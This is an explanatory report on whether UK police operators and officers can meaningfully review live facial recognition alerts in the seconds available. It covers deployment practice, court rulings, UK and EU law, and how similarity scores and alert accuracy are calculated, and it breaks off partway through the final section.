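# Human review of live facial recognition alerts: can a police operator judge a match in seconds?

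## How an alert is made, who reviews it and how many seconds they have

Live facial recognition (LFR) software compares faces in a live camera feed with images of people the police are looking for, and alerts officers to possible matches. British forces use it in shopping streets, at railway stations and around large events, mainly to find wanted people and to check on people under court orders. Forces say that a human always decides whether to act on an alert. In *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, a statement issued after a High Court ruling in April 2026, the Metropolitan Police, London's largest force, says that trained officers assess alerts on the ground and that technology "never replaces professional judgement".

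At least 13 forces had used live facial recognition by December 2025, according to the government guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* gives the newest figures: Hampshire and Isle of Wight Constabulary scanned 406,001 faces in 20 deployments over a year, and Suffolk Constabulary scanned 82,590 in three operations in August 2026. The Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025, according to The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*, and made 962 arrests after deployments, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.

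Police also use facial recognition in two ways that put far less time pressure on the reviewer. Retrospective facial recognition searches stored police images for a face taken from existing footage or a photograph. The software returns a list of the most similar images, a trained operator looks through them, and an investigating officer makes further checks. Neither has to decide before the person walks away. Officers use operator-initiated facial recognition when they have already stopped someone who cannot or will not give a name. The officer takes a photograph and an app compares it with a list of known people. South Wales Police and Gwent Police use such an app, and the Metropolitan Police have announced a six-month trial with a small number of trained users.

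### From the camera to the pavement

Suppose a man walks along a shopping street towards a police van with cameras on its roof. Before the deployment, officers loaded a watchlist, the set of images of people they are looking for on that occasion. A watchlist is normally a subset of a much larger image collection, according to the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), a vocabulary that police chiefs have adopted for England and Wales. Even so, the Metropolitan Police's list held about 17,000 people in May 2026, The Straits Times reported, and most of the images were custody photographs.

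The software can work only on faces inside the zone of recognition, the small space in front of the camera where focus, light and resolution are good enough. *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), guidance from the US Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC), gives the example of a two-megapixel camera, which covers a strip only 1.53 metres wide if the software needs 80 pixels between a person's eyes.

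When the man steps into the zone, the software finds his face in the video and turns it into a template, a list of numbers that represents his facial features. It can do this many times as he approaches; OSAC puts the usual processing rate for a fast-moving crowd at 15 to 20 frames a second. The software then compares his template with those of the watchlist images. Each comparison produces a similarity score, which is not a probability but a measure of how alike the two templates are on that algorithm's own scale.

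Officers set a threshold in advance. If no score exceeds it, the software deletes the man's image and template at once, so no one reviews them. If a score exceeds it, the system raises an alert that shows the man's face from the video and the watchlist photograph it resembles. An LFR operator, the person at the screen, assesses the alert first. An engagement officer on the street then decides whether to approach him. If the officer approaches, he or she questions the man, checks his identity and reports the outcome to the operator.

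The Straits Times watched this sequence in Victoria, central London. Within an hour the system alerted an officer in the control van, and officers on the street approached a man, questioned him briefly and let him go. The police later said the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. About half an hour afterwards there was a second alert, and two officers stopped and handcuffed a man in a grey hoodie and a baseball cap. Alerts can be this sparse even at large events. Greater Manchester Police had 34 over the two days of a carnival in August 2026, according to Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition*. An operator may therefore wait a long time and then have to judge a pair of faces immediately.

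The threshold determines how much reaches the operator. British Transport Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2026) gives the railway force's setting as 0.64. A lower setting catches more people on the watchlist and also raises more alerts on people who are not on it; a higher one lets more of the people on the watchlist walk past unnoticed. Two rates describe the result:

- The true positive identification rate is the share of passes by people on the watchlist that trigger a correct alert. Police measure it by adding staff volunteers to the watchlist and sending them through the crowd, because nobody knows how many wanted people passed without an alert.
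- The false positive identification rate is the share of people not on the watchlist who nevertheless trigger an alert. In the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) the recommended level for most scenarios is 0.1% or less.

About 20,000 people pass the cameras in an average Hampshire deployment. At the ceiling of one false alert per 1,000 passers-by, reviewers would have 20 false alerts to catch, though forces report far fewer.

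### The two reviewers

The College calls the human assessment of an alert "adjudication". Under its definition, the engagement officer decides whether to engage, supported by the operator "as needed". The operator's main job is to run the system, consider alerts and help the engagement officer decide.

Both are doing what psychologists call unfamiliar face matching, which is deciding whether two images of strangers show the same person. Rejecting a match the system proposed is called an override. A reviewer who accepts a match against their own judgement or other evidence shows automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output. The presentation is never neutral, because reviewers see a pair of images only after the software has found a resemblance.

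The College expects reviewers to compare the two faces and also consider what may have affected the alert: subject factors, such as a head covering, a cigarette or a downward glance while passing the camera; system factors, such as the algorithm; and environmental factors, such as dim light, glare or rain. They have to do this while the person keeps walking.

An operator can dismiss an alert at the screen, but confirming a match is left to the officer who stops the person. A false alert would ordinarily mean an alert on someone who is not the person in the watchlist image, but under the College's definitions an alert becomes a "false alert" as soon as an operator dismisses it. If an officer stops the person and finds that the match was wrong, the College calls it a "confirmed false alert". The distinction matters for the records because when an operator dismisses an alert and the person walks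 on, nobody finds out who they were. OSAC points out that some of these dismissed alerts may have been correct.

Under the Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026), written for immigration enforcement, the operator may favour approaching someone, but the engagement officer must be satisfied that there is a match and must make the final decision. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) is less strict in places. Its section on roles also gives the final decision to the engagement officer, but its step-by-step account has the operator "or" the engagement officer review the alert and decide whether to engage. Read literally, the step-by-step wording lets one person do the whole review.

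The two roles also differ in preparation. British Transport Police require operators to complete a course from the software supplier and be signed off as competent before they use the live system. Engagement officers must understand how the system performs and receive a full operational briefing before a deployment. OSAC compares the operator's task with that of a facial assessor, a recognised role in forensic face comparison, and advises agencies to select suitable people for it as well as train them.

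In those first seconds, the reviewers decide whether to approach someone. British Transport Police instruct officers that an alert alone cannot justify an arrest, a search or detention. The force tells them to make further checks first, unless the person refuses to cooperate and the officer genuinely believes that action cannot wait. These checks can reveal a reviewer's mistake, but by then officers have already stopped an innocent person.

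### What appears on the screen and the handset

OSAC recommends that an alert contain the face from the video, the watchlist image and the details held about the person on the watchlist. It also recommends including the full video frame, with other people's faces obscured, to help the operator find the person in the crowd. Under British Transport Police's policy, the system shows the reviewer both images and information on why the person may be of interest. *Police use of facial recognition* reports that the system also sends the camera still and the watchlist image to officers on the street. An engagement officer who is close enough can also see the person's face directly, which the operator in the van may not be able to do.

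Less information is available about the screens. Newsbomb's *Daily Mail* (2026) describes two monitors in a van, split into sections, with red boxes around the faces of passers-by. It is a weak source because it is a Greek retelling of a British newspaper report.

It is less clear whether the reviewer also sees the similarity score. OSAC leaves the score out of its list of what an alert should contain, although it assumes that the software logs one for every alert. British Transport Police mention two images but no score in their account of the review. The operator's display may still show the score, since a supplier could easily add it. The Metropolitan Police, by contrast, explain in their policy on retrospective searches that the system generates a similarity score for each image comparison and that a higher score means greater similarity.

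Video quality also limits the review. British Transport Police say that current systems typically need 20 to 100 pixels between the centres of the eyes. At the lower end, the reviewer is comparing a very small image of a face with a custody photograph, and more time would not add detail to that image.

### Recognition time and walking distance

The College defines recognition time as the average time between a person on the watchlist passing a camera and the system generating an alert. It adds that acting on an alert always takes longer. This is because the operator still has to assess the images and pass the alert on after it appears, and the engagement officer has to make the final decision. The College asks only that recognition time be short enough for an effective response before the person has moved too far away.

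The College gives no number of seconds for this, and neither do British Transport Police, whose policy repeats the College's remarks on the time needed to act almost word for word. Neither body includes the length of the human review among its performance metrics. The part of OSAC's framework on measuring human decisions counts their outcomes, not how long they take. The Home Office requires its operators to log their assessment of each alert, the decision and the result of any engagement, but not how long the assessment took. None of these documents shows how long a typical review lasts or sets a minimum time for comparing the faces.

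Without a measured time limit, walking speed gives a rough one. At an ordinary pace of about 1.4 metres a second, a person is 14 metres from the point of capture after 10 seconds and 42 metres away after 30. In a busy street or a station, they may by then have turned a corner or reached a platform. Those 30 seconds have to cover the software's processing, the operator's comparison of the faces, the message to an officer on the street, the officer's own check and the search for the right person in the crowd.

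Police can arrange a deployment to allow more time for review. Engagement officers who stand 40 metres beyond the camera, on the route people are taking, have almost 29 seconds before the person reaches them. Officers can also follow someone on foot while a colleague looks at the match again, and people move more slowly in a queue or at a gate than in a street. The distance therefore constrains how police set up the deployment but doesn't fix a deadline for every alert. However, if the person turns into a side street after 10 seconds, that is all the time the officers have.

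The software's settings also use up some of the time. OSAC describes three ways of choosing what the operator receives. The software can send the earliest frame that scores above the threshold, which gives the most warning but may not be the best picture for a human to judge. It can instead keep tracking the person and send the highest-scoring frame, which should be a better image but leaves less time before the person walks out of the zone. It can also send a short video clip, which gives the operator more to compare but may take longer to review. In a crowd, the system may have too many faces to process, and so respond late or skip frames and miss people altogether.

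### Vans, lampposts and remote monitoring

Vans are the familiar form of British LFR, and the government introduced 10 more in August 2025. British Transport Police instead began a six-month trial of a mobile camera column at London Bridge station on 11 February 2026 (Computer Weekly, *British Transport Police start using live facial recognition*). With either, police bring the cameras to a site for a few hours and can place officers around them to suit the flow of people.

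After a six-month pilot in Croydon, the Metropolitan Police plan to mount fixed cameras on lampposts and similar street furniture across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026 (Police Professional, *MPS plans static LFR rollout in the West End*, 2026). *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras* (Local Government Lawyer) describes the change as a move to semi-permanent infrastructure. Officers will monitor the cameras remotely, and the force will switch them on only during deployments with officers present (Computer Weekly, *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion*).

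The walking distances stay the same when the operator moves to a distant room, but the review changes. An operator in a van is near the people on the screen and the engagement officers, and can speak to the officers directly. A remote operator has only what the cameras and colleagues supply, and has to send any doubts about a match by radio or handset along with the images. The equipment may also add a delay. OSAC lists support for an immediate response as an advantage of a server beside the cameras, and the speed of response to the field as a drawback of a central one. Cameras that detect faces and send only those reduce the amount of data sent. Remote monitoring does not have to use a central server, and it is unclear from the published accounts of the London plan which design the force will use.

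Immigration enforcement at UK ports involves more people. Under the Home Office's procedures, police run the equipment and a police officer reviews the alert first. If that officer sees a match, an immigration officer also reviews the images. Both must agree before the immigration officer sends a description of the person to a colleague, who approaches the passenger and establishes identity, nationality and lawful status. The second reviewer can reject a wrong match before anyone is stopped, but the extra handover takes time, and the colleague has to pick out the right passenger from a description.

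## The argument that seconds are too few, and the standard the law sets

The second reviewer at a port helps only if both reviewers can judge the match independently. Critics doubt that even one reviewer can judge it properly in the time a live alert allows. If they are right, officers could look at every alert, as forces promise, and still stop people whom a careful comparison would have cleared.

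### The argument in six steps

The critics' case combines several claims that need separate evidence:

1. A review protects a passer-by only if the reviewer has usable information, enough time, the skill to compare two unfamiliar faces, and the freedom to reject the match.
2. A live alert limits the information. The reviewer receives two images that the software has selected because they look alike, and the one from the street may be small, dark or blurred.
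3. A live alert limits the time, because the person keeps walking.
4. A live alert limits the skill available. An investigator with a stored image can send a difficult pair to a specialist, whereas an operator in a van has to rely on whoever is on duty.
5. A live alert limits the freedom to say no. The software has already proposed a match, and letting a wanted person go may look like a worse mistake than speaking to the wrong one.
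6. The decision may therefore be the software's in practice, even though an officer formally makes it.

Pete Fussey, Daragh Murray and Amy Stevens made this kind of argument to a House of Lords committee in 2021. Sociologists quoted by Computer Weekly add that with LFR the suspicion starts with the software, rather than with an officer who recognises a wanted man in the street. Officers become "more akin to intermediaries" who interpret a suggestion and act on it. Fussey concludes in a 2025 book chapter, *Facial recognition*, that the technology is profoundly affecting the nature of suspicion.

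In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, examined 41 policies that rely on a human check. He argued that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies expect of them, and that the promise of a check makes it easier for agencies to adopt poor tools. He proposed that an agency should have to show that its form of oversight works before it uses an algorithm. For LFR, a police force would have to produce evidence that its reviewers' checks work, rather than leaving critics to prove that they fail.

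The first premise makes the argument easier to win than it looks, because the lack of any one condition is enough to prove it. An officer with a sharp image, plenty of time and a talent for faces protects nobody if she approaches every person the system picks out. But according to premises 2 to 5, live alerts only limit each condition, and a limited amount may still be enough. Ten seconds is ample for rejecting a match between a teenager and a man of 60, but it may be far too little for two men of the same age and build. The conclusion depends on how often reviewers face the harder kind of pair, which software that selects for resemblance tends to produce.

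The time limit also varies by location. In *R (Thompson and Carlo)*, a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy, the force gave the High Court figures for two deployments in late 2024. An average of 97 faces a minute passed the camera at the Westfield centre in Shepherd's Bush, and about nine a minute at Thornton Heath. During a ten-second review, about 16 other people would pass the camera at Westfield and one or two at Thornton Heath. Officers at the busier site have to compare the faces quickly and then find the right person among many others.

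The Metropolitan Police's policy can be read in two ways on how free officers are to decide against approaching someone after an alert. Under the passage quoted in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), an alert must not lead automatically to an approach, but officers are generally expected to approach the person, "subject to" their assessment of the match and of any risk. This could mean that officers should act once they are satisfied with the match. An officer in a hurry could also take it to mean that approaching is the default and that they need a reason not to.

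Each premise needs a different kind of test:

| Claim | Evidence that would test it | Result that would weaken the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Too little information | Tests of reviewers with images of the quality they normally receive, with and without the similarity score | Reviewers separate right matches from wrong ones reliably |
| Too little time | Experiments that vary the viewing time, and logs of how long real reviews last | Accuracy stops improving after a few seconds |
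| Too little skill | Face-matching tests taken by working operators and engagement officers | Officers do much better than the general public |
| Too little freedom | Experiments in which only some people see the machine's answer, and observation of deployments | People reject wrong matches equally often in both groups |
| The software decides in practice | False alerts that supervisors plant in a working deployment | Reviewers reject most of them |

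Planting test alerts would come closest to showing directly whether operators can judge a match in seconds, because supervisors would know in advance which matches were wrong. Ordinary deployment records can't show this, because no one establishes whether the dismissed matches were correct.

White, Towler and colleagues, a group of cognitive scientists, forensic psychologists and legal scholars, also gave Parliament evidence on skill in *Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*. The paper covers forensic use, where reviewers usually have more time than at a live deployment.

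### Four replies

**The decision is only whether to speak to someone.** Officers often approach people on much weaker grounds, such as a rough description over the radio. If a wrong match leads only to a short conversation with an innocent person, a few seconds of review may be proportionate. The Metropolitan Police and British Transport Police policies also normally require more than an alert for an arrest, a search or detention.

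This reply assumes that the conversation stays voluntary. In law the person can often refuse to answer and walk away, but someone facing two officers may not know that or may be afraid to try. Refusing can also escalate the encounter. When Shaun Thompson, one of the two claimants in the High Court case, declined to give fingerprints after a false alert, officers threatened him with arrest. The reply is convincing when the exchange is brief and polite, but much less so once officers insist on proof of identity.

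**The officer's conversation with the person is a second, slower check.** The officer can ask for a name, look at a document and consult police records. These do not depend on the resemblance between two faces, so they can expose an error made by both the software and the reviewer. This is a serious objection to the claim that the software decides who gets arrested.

The second check is a weaker answer to the claim that the software decides who gets stopped, because it begins only after the stop. The officer also needs something to check, and people in Britain do not have to carry identity documents. A visitor or a teenager may have nothing to show. An officer who arrives convinced that the match is right may treat hesitation as evasion. The conversation can correct a false match, but if the operator wrongly dismissed a correct alert, no conversation takes place.

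**False alerts are rare.** Lindsey Chiswick leads on facial recognition for the Metropolitan Police and for police chiefs nationally. In *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*, an article on the website of the Malaysian newspaper The Star, she says the force had 10 false alerts in the year in which its system scanned more than 3 million faces. That is about one false alert for every 300,000 faces, so the risk to any one passer-by is tiny.

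A reviewer sees only the faces that trigger an alert. Holgate and Farbey record that from January to early September 2024 the Metropolitan Police had one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and that false alerts made up 2.1% of all alerts. At that rate, a reviewer who approved every alert without looking would be right about 98 times in 100. A low number of wrong stops therefore shows that the software performed well in those deployments, but not that the review prevented any.

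How rare false alerts are also depends on choices that police can change. In tests by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, the false positive identification rate at a threshold of 0.6 was about one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000 people and one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. The force has since raised its threshold to 0.64, but it could lower it again or use a longer watchlist.

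Even if the total number of errors is low, they may also fall more heavily on some groups than others. The force told the court that the laboratory had found no statistically significant differences by race or gender, and the claimants did not dispute this. PoliticsHome reports that Fussey has argued the finding at 0.6 has a "weak statistical basis" because the analysis covered only seven errors. With so few, a real difference between groups could easily go unnoticed.

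**An imperfect check is better than sending officers after everyone the software picks out**, because a reviewer can reject some of the wrong matches. Chiswick also said that officers had identified all 10 false alerts as wrong and that no false alert had ever led to an arrest.

The gain depends on when officers find the mistake. Holgate and Farbey give a slightly different count for January to 10 October 2025, with 12 false alerts, four of which led to no engagement. On those figures, the review in the first seconds spared at most four people an approach, and perhaps fewer, since officers may have failed to reach some of them. Officers had to correct the other eight mistakes by talking to the people they approached.

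A check also has drawbacks. Suppose that 1,000 alerts include 21 false ones, in line with the 2024 rate. A reviewer who rejects two-thirds of the false alerts spares 14 people a stop. If the same reviewer wrongly rejects just 2% of the correct alerts, about 20 people whom the police are looking for walk away. The reviewer's error rates are invented, but they show why "better than none" needs figures for both kinds of mistake. Green's objection also applies here, because a force that trusts the reviewer may accept a lower threshold or a longer watchlist, which may produce more false alerts than the reviewer removes.

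After these replies, the dispute is about the stop itself. Later checks protect against a wrongful arrest, but the first review, where time is shortest, is the only protection against a wrongful approach.

### Reasonable suspicion

Police in England and Wales may ask anyone who they are and what they are doing. They need reasonable suspicion to stop and detain someone for questioning about a suspected crime, and without it the person does not have to answer. Yeung and Li (2025), in *From ‘wild west’ to ‘responsible’ AI testing ‘in-the-wild’*, argue that an LFR alert does not supply that suspicion on its own, mainly because a match is a probabilistic estimate and may be wrong. An officer should therefore approach on the understanding that the person is free not to cooperate.

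Their view is a reading of the law, not a court ruling. A fair objection is that reasonable suspicion does not require certainty, and if 98% of alerts are correct, an alert is more reliable than many of the tip-offs officers act on. But that percentage is an average for one force over one period, and the share of correct alerts changes with the threshold, the watchlist and how many people on it walk past. The officer also has to justify suspecting the particular person the system flagged.

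Even a correct match may not be evidence of a crime. The Metropolitan Police can put missing people on a watchlist, and also people under court orders, who may be obeying them. A match with someone in either group indicates who the person probably is, but the officer needs other grounds to suspect an offence, such as evidence that the person is breaking an order.

The quality of the human comparison therefore matters legally. If an alert is not enough, the officer must add something to it, such as a careful look at the two faces, an answer to a question or a record on a police database. An officer who approves the match because the system proposed it still has only the alert as a ground. For this reason, Yeung and Li call for training and clear procedures. They note that evaluators of the London trials had seen officers act on a presumption in favour of intervening.

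### What the courts have said about the human check

The Court of Appeal considered the human check in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the first major British case on LFR. It found the deployments unlawful because the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, its data protection assessment was inadequate, and it had breached the public sector equality duty. That duty requires public bodies to consider how their actions may affect different groups, including people of different races and sexes. Yeung and Li explain that the force could not rely on the developer's unsupported assurances about the diversity of its training data.

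South Wales Police had argued that an officer's review of each alert was a failsafe. The Court of Appeal did not accept that this satisfied the equality duty. The duty concerns the steps an authority takes to inform itself about possible discrimination, so a later check on individual matches cannot replace them. The court added that humans also make mistakes, particularly when identifying people. It did not test how well the South Wales officers compared faces, and it set no minimum standard for their review.

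The court used the word "crucial" for a different safeguard. According to Holgate and Farbey's summary of the judgment, this was the automatic and almost immediate deletion of data on people who do not match, with no opportunity for a human to see it. Deletion protects the great majority of people, who never trigger an alert, but does not help anyone who does.

The Court of Appeal also regarded the effect on Edward Bridges as negligible. The cameras may have scanned him, but no officer stopped him. The court did not accept that the effect was greater because many other people were in the same position. Police can fairly cite that reasoning for the crowd as a whole, but it does not cover someone whom officers stop after a false alert.

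The High Court's ruling of 21 April 2026 in *Thompson and Carlo* is narrower than some accounts suggest. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy that the Metropolitan Police adopted in September 2024, arguing that it gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use LFR. The court had to decide whether the policy had the "quality of law" that the European Convention on Human Rights requires. This means that people must be able to find the policy, understand it and foresee to a reasonable degree how it will affect them, and that it must guard against arbitrary decisions.

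The judges, Holgate and Farbey, dismissed the claim because of the limits on police use of live facial recognition (LFR). Officers may use LFR only at crime or missing-person hotspots, in certain security operations, or where specific intelligence suggests that a person they are seeking will be present. The rules on locations, watchlists and authorisation work together, and a senior officer must refuse a disproportionate deployment.

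The judges did not decide whether any particular deployment was proportionate, because the claimants did not raise the point. They also did not rule on Thompson's own stop in February 2024, which took place under an earlier policy, because he had withdrawn that part of the claim in return for a settlement payment. They did not examine whether officers compare faces well. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) gives reasons on foreseeability, operational experience, the comparison with *Bridges*, crowded places, protest and discrimination, but none on how an officer judges a match.

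The judgment describes the rules on adjudication and the training that the policy requires, which is evidence of what the Metropolitan Police tell their officers to do. After the ruling, the force said that technology never replaces professional judgement, but the court made no such finding. It is unclear whether the claimants have appealed.

### When a decision counts as automated

Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, restricts when British police can take "significant" decisions by solely automated means. A decision is significant if it has an adverse legal effect on a person or a similarly serious one. It is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. If such a decision relies on biometric identification, police may fully automate it only with the person's explicit consent or where the law requires or authorises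 it.

For LFR, two points remain open:

- An arrest is clearly a significant decision, but an officer takes it after speaking to the person, so some human involvement is almost certain. The decision to approach is the one most likely to follow the software closely, and a force can argue that a conversation is not serious enough for the rules to apply.
- The Act does not say how long a person must look at a match, or how often they must be willing to reject one, for their involvement to be meaningful. An officer who routinely approves alerts after a glance has taken part in the decision, but a court might still find that the part was not meaningful.

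The word "meaningful" is useful to critics because it lets them question what an officer contributes, even when one is present. To rely on it, they would need the kind of evidence in the table above.

### The European Union's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act does not bind British police, but it contains the most specific legal rule on checking a biometric match. It bans police from using live facial recognition in public spaces except for a short list of purposes, including searching for certain victims and missing people, preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes. *Policing Facial Recognition* (Gikay, 2025) describes the Act as allowing police to use the technology for serious crime. Police can use it for the listed purposes only if their member state's national law also allows it.

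Article 5(3) requires a court or an independent administrative authority to approve each use beforehand. In an urgent case police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. The authority approves the operation, not individual alerts, so it can't correct a wrong match on the street. The article also forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output. As in Britain, a force could argue that a request to talk has no such effect.

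Article 14 requires that people who oversee high-risk systems, including those for remote biometric identification, be able to interpret the output, stay aware of automation bias and disregard the result. It also says that nobody may act on a match from a biometric identification system unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

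The British arrangement of an operator and an engagement officer could meet such a rule if each compared the faces and either could refuse. British Transport Police's wording would not meet it, because it allows the operator "or" the engagement officer to decide. The Home Office's two-officer procedure at ports comes closer, although the second officer may know that the first has already accepted the match. The Act requires separate verification but does not say that the second reviewer must be unaware of the first one's answer. It also sets no minimum time, and its recitals, the explanatory text before the articles, say that the requirement should not cause unnecessary delay.

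The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A member state could therefore remove the second reviewer from the deployments where operators have the least time. The other duties in Article 14 would still apply.

Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025. The duties for this category of high-risk system, including the two-person check in Article 14, were due to apply in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Police in the EU therefore need approval for live use, but Article 14 does not yet oblige them to have two people confirm a match.

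### British legislation in preparation

Britain has no statute specific to police use of live facial recognition. Forces rely on their common-law powers, general data protection and equality law, human rights law and their own policies. Asress Gikay argued in a 2023 article that existing laws already address most of the risks, according to Biometric Update's *UK academic argues for local policy updates on live facial recognition*. Yeung and Li, by contrast, want a clear framework for trials of such technology and consider the safeguards in past trials inadequate.

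The Home Office began a public consultation in 2025 on a legal framework for police use of facial recognition and other biometric technologies. In response, Gikay (2026) proposed an independent oversight body and levels of authorisation that would vary with the use. He contrasted this with the complete ban in public spaces that the barrister Matthew Ryder called for in 2022, and with the moratorium that Fussey, Murray and Big Brother Watch support. Stricter authorisation would affect where and why police use live facial recognition, but it would change how operators review alerts only if the approving body also asked for evidence about the reviewers.

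The government has continued to support expansion. Its White Paper on police reform of 26 January 2026 proposed wider use of AI and £26 million for a national facial recognition system, according to *Policing at the AI frontier*, a briefing by the law firm DWF. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has pressed ministers on the safeguards. Its *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) records that the committee's chair wrote to the Home Secretary in December 2025 about the use of the technology on children and about racial and gender bias, received a reply from the policing minister in February, and wrote again in March.

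A consultation and a White Paper do not change the law, and it is unclear when a bill will follow or whether it will set a standard for reviewing alerts. Until legislation sets one, reviewers' detailed instructions come mainly from police force policies. Each force can rewrite its own policy, as the Metropolitan Police did in September 2024.

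## What a similarity score tells the reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require reviewers to be able to interpret the software's output. For an LFR operator, that output is an alert based on a similarity score. The score determines which pairs of faces reach the screen, even if the operator never sees it, and some officers have treated a high score as proof of identity. How much a reviewer could learn from the score depends on how the software calculates it.

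### From a face to a list of numbers

Commercial suppliers rarely publish their networks, but academic models illustrate the principle. The software finds the face and a few landmarks, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. It uses these points only to straighten and crop the picture, so that every face sits in roughly the same position. The specialised face recognition models tested in *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues, 2026) use a cropped picture 112 pixels wide and 112 high. Each pixel has three colour values, so the picture consists of 37,632 numbers.

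A neural network reduces a face image in stages. In the standard design that Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, the image's grid shrinks from 112 by 112 points to 7 by 7, while the number of values at each point grows from 3 to 512. A final step condenses these values into a single list of 512 numbers, the template.

Developers train the network on large sets of labelled photographs, adjusting it until pictures of the same person produce similar templates and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. Nobody decides what each of the 512 numbers should stand for, and the network may spread information about the nose over hundreds of them, mixed with information about everything else.

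To compare two templates, A and B, the software typically calculates their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

A · B is the first number in A times the first in B, plus the second times the second, and so on. |A| is the length of A, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The answer is 1 if the two templates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

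Suppose templates had only three numbers. The watchlist photograph gives (2, 1, 2), one passer-by gives (2, 2, 1) and another gives (1, −2, 2). Each template has a length of 3, because the squares of its numbers add up to 9.

- First passer-by: (2×2 + 1×2 + 2×1) / (3×3) = 8/9, or about 0.89.
- Second passer-by: (2×1 + 1×(−2) + 2×2) / (3×3) = 4/9, or about 0.44.

With a threshold of 0.6, the system raises an alert for the first passer-by but not the second. An operator can't reconstruct the faces from a score of 0.89, because many other pairs of templates would give the same score.

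### Measurements, features and the single number

Some early face recognition systems measured the distances between the eyes, nose and mouth, as Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) recount in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*. Many people imagine that the software still works this way, but those systems were too inaccurate for governments, which typically want software to miss fewer than 5% of true matches while wrongly matching at most one pair of strangers in 1,000. On good images, modern software can miss fewer than 1% of true matches while wrongly matching fewer than one pair of strangers in a million.

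Forensic examiners stopped identifying people from facial measurements because measurements taken from photographs are unreliable. If a man's eyes are 63 millimetres apart and he turns his head by 20 degrees, they appear about 59 millimetres apart, a change as large as the real difference between many pairs of people. A camera close to the face enlarges the nose relative to the ears, and a smile widens the mouth. Low resolution adds to the error. When the eyes are 20 pixels apart in the image, misplacing one landmark by a single pixel changes the measured distance by 5%.

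Trained examiners instead compare the faces feature by feature. They look at the shape of the ears, nostrils and eyelids, and at creases, moles and scars, and consider whether pose, lighting or the passage of time could explain each difference. Edakoth and colleagues point out that examiners learn not to rely on their overall impression of a face, and that many people who review matches have neither the training nor the time for such a comparison, which can take hours in casework. Even the laboratory test in Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues' *Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025) gave examiners 30 seconds for each pair.

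A similarity score is one number for the whole face, and Ozturk and colleagues conclude that it gives no insight into how the software arrived at it. An examiner's notes might record that the ears match but the hairline does not, and a colleague can look at the same ears and disagree. The operator can't check the software's reasoning in this way and can only compare the two faces from scratch.

An operator's own comparison of the faces can still help, because a person may use information that the software ignores. Edakoth and colleagues give scars, marks and tattoos as examples. Ozturk and colleagues also found that a network trained only on the central quarter of the face picture was almost as accurate as one trained on the whole picture, averaging 94.4% against 95.1% over seven sets of photographs. An operator who notices that the ears don't match may therefore be adding evidence that had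 little effect on the score, but only if the ears are visible and the operator thinks to look at them.

### Why 0.64 is not 64%

Each supplier chooses its own scale for similarity scores, so a score between 0 and 1 is not a probability and a score out of 100 is not a percentage, though they look like it. The cosine of 0.44 in the example becomes 72 if a supplier shifts and stretches the scale to run from 0 to 100, but the threshold would still reject that pair. Phillips and colleagues instead added up the differences between the corresponding numbers in two templates, so a lower result meant more similar faces. They then rescaled the results to compare them with people's ratings.

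Edakoth and colleagues could not use the same score threshold for their four commercial algorithms, so they set separate thresholds for each one based on how often it wrongly matched two different people.

Essex Police's choice of threshold shows how easily the scales are confused. The force said it would set its threshold "at 0.6 or above" because false alerts were then equitable across demographic groups. According to Computer Weekly and Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, campaigners noticed that this figure came from tests of NEC's algorithm, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. Essex uses Corsight's. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which describes later tests of the Corsight software, gives the force's threshold as 55. On the same test footage, both algorithms caught about 89% of people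 on the watchlist, Corsight's at 55 and NEC's at 0.60, so moving the decimal point doesn't convert one scale to the other.

### The chance that an alert is right

Even on a single algorithm's scale, the same score can be strong evidence in one deployment and weak in another. The chance that an alert is right depends on three quantities: the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist (p), the true positive identification rate (T) and the false positive identification rate (F). The formula is a form of Bayes' theorem:

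share of alerts that are right = (p × T) / (p × T + (1 − p) × F)

The numerator counts correct alerts, and the denominator adds the false ones. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives realistic values for T and F. With a threshold of 55 and a watchlist of 18,000 images, T was 89% and F was about one in 5,700.

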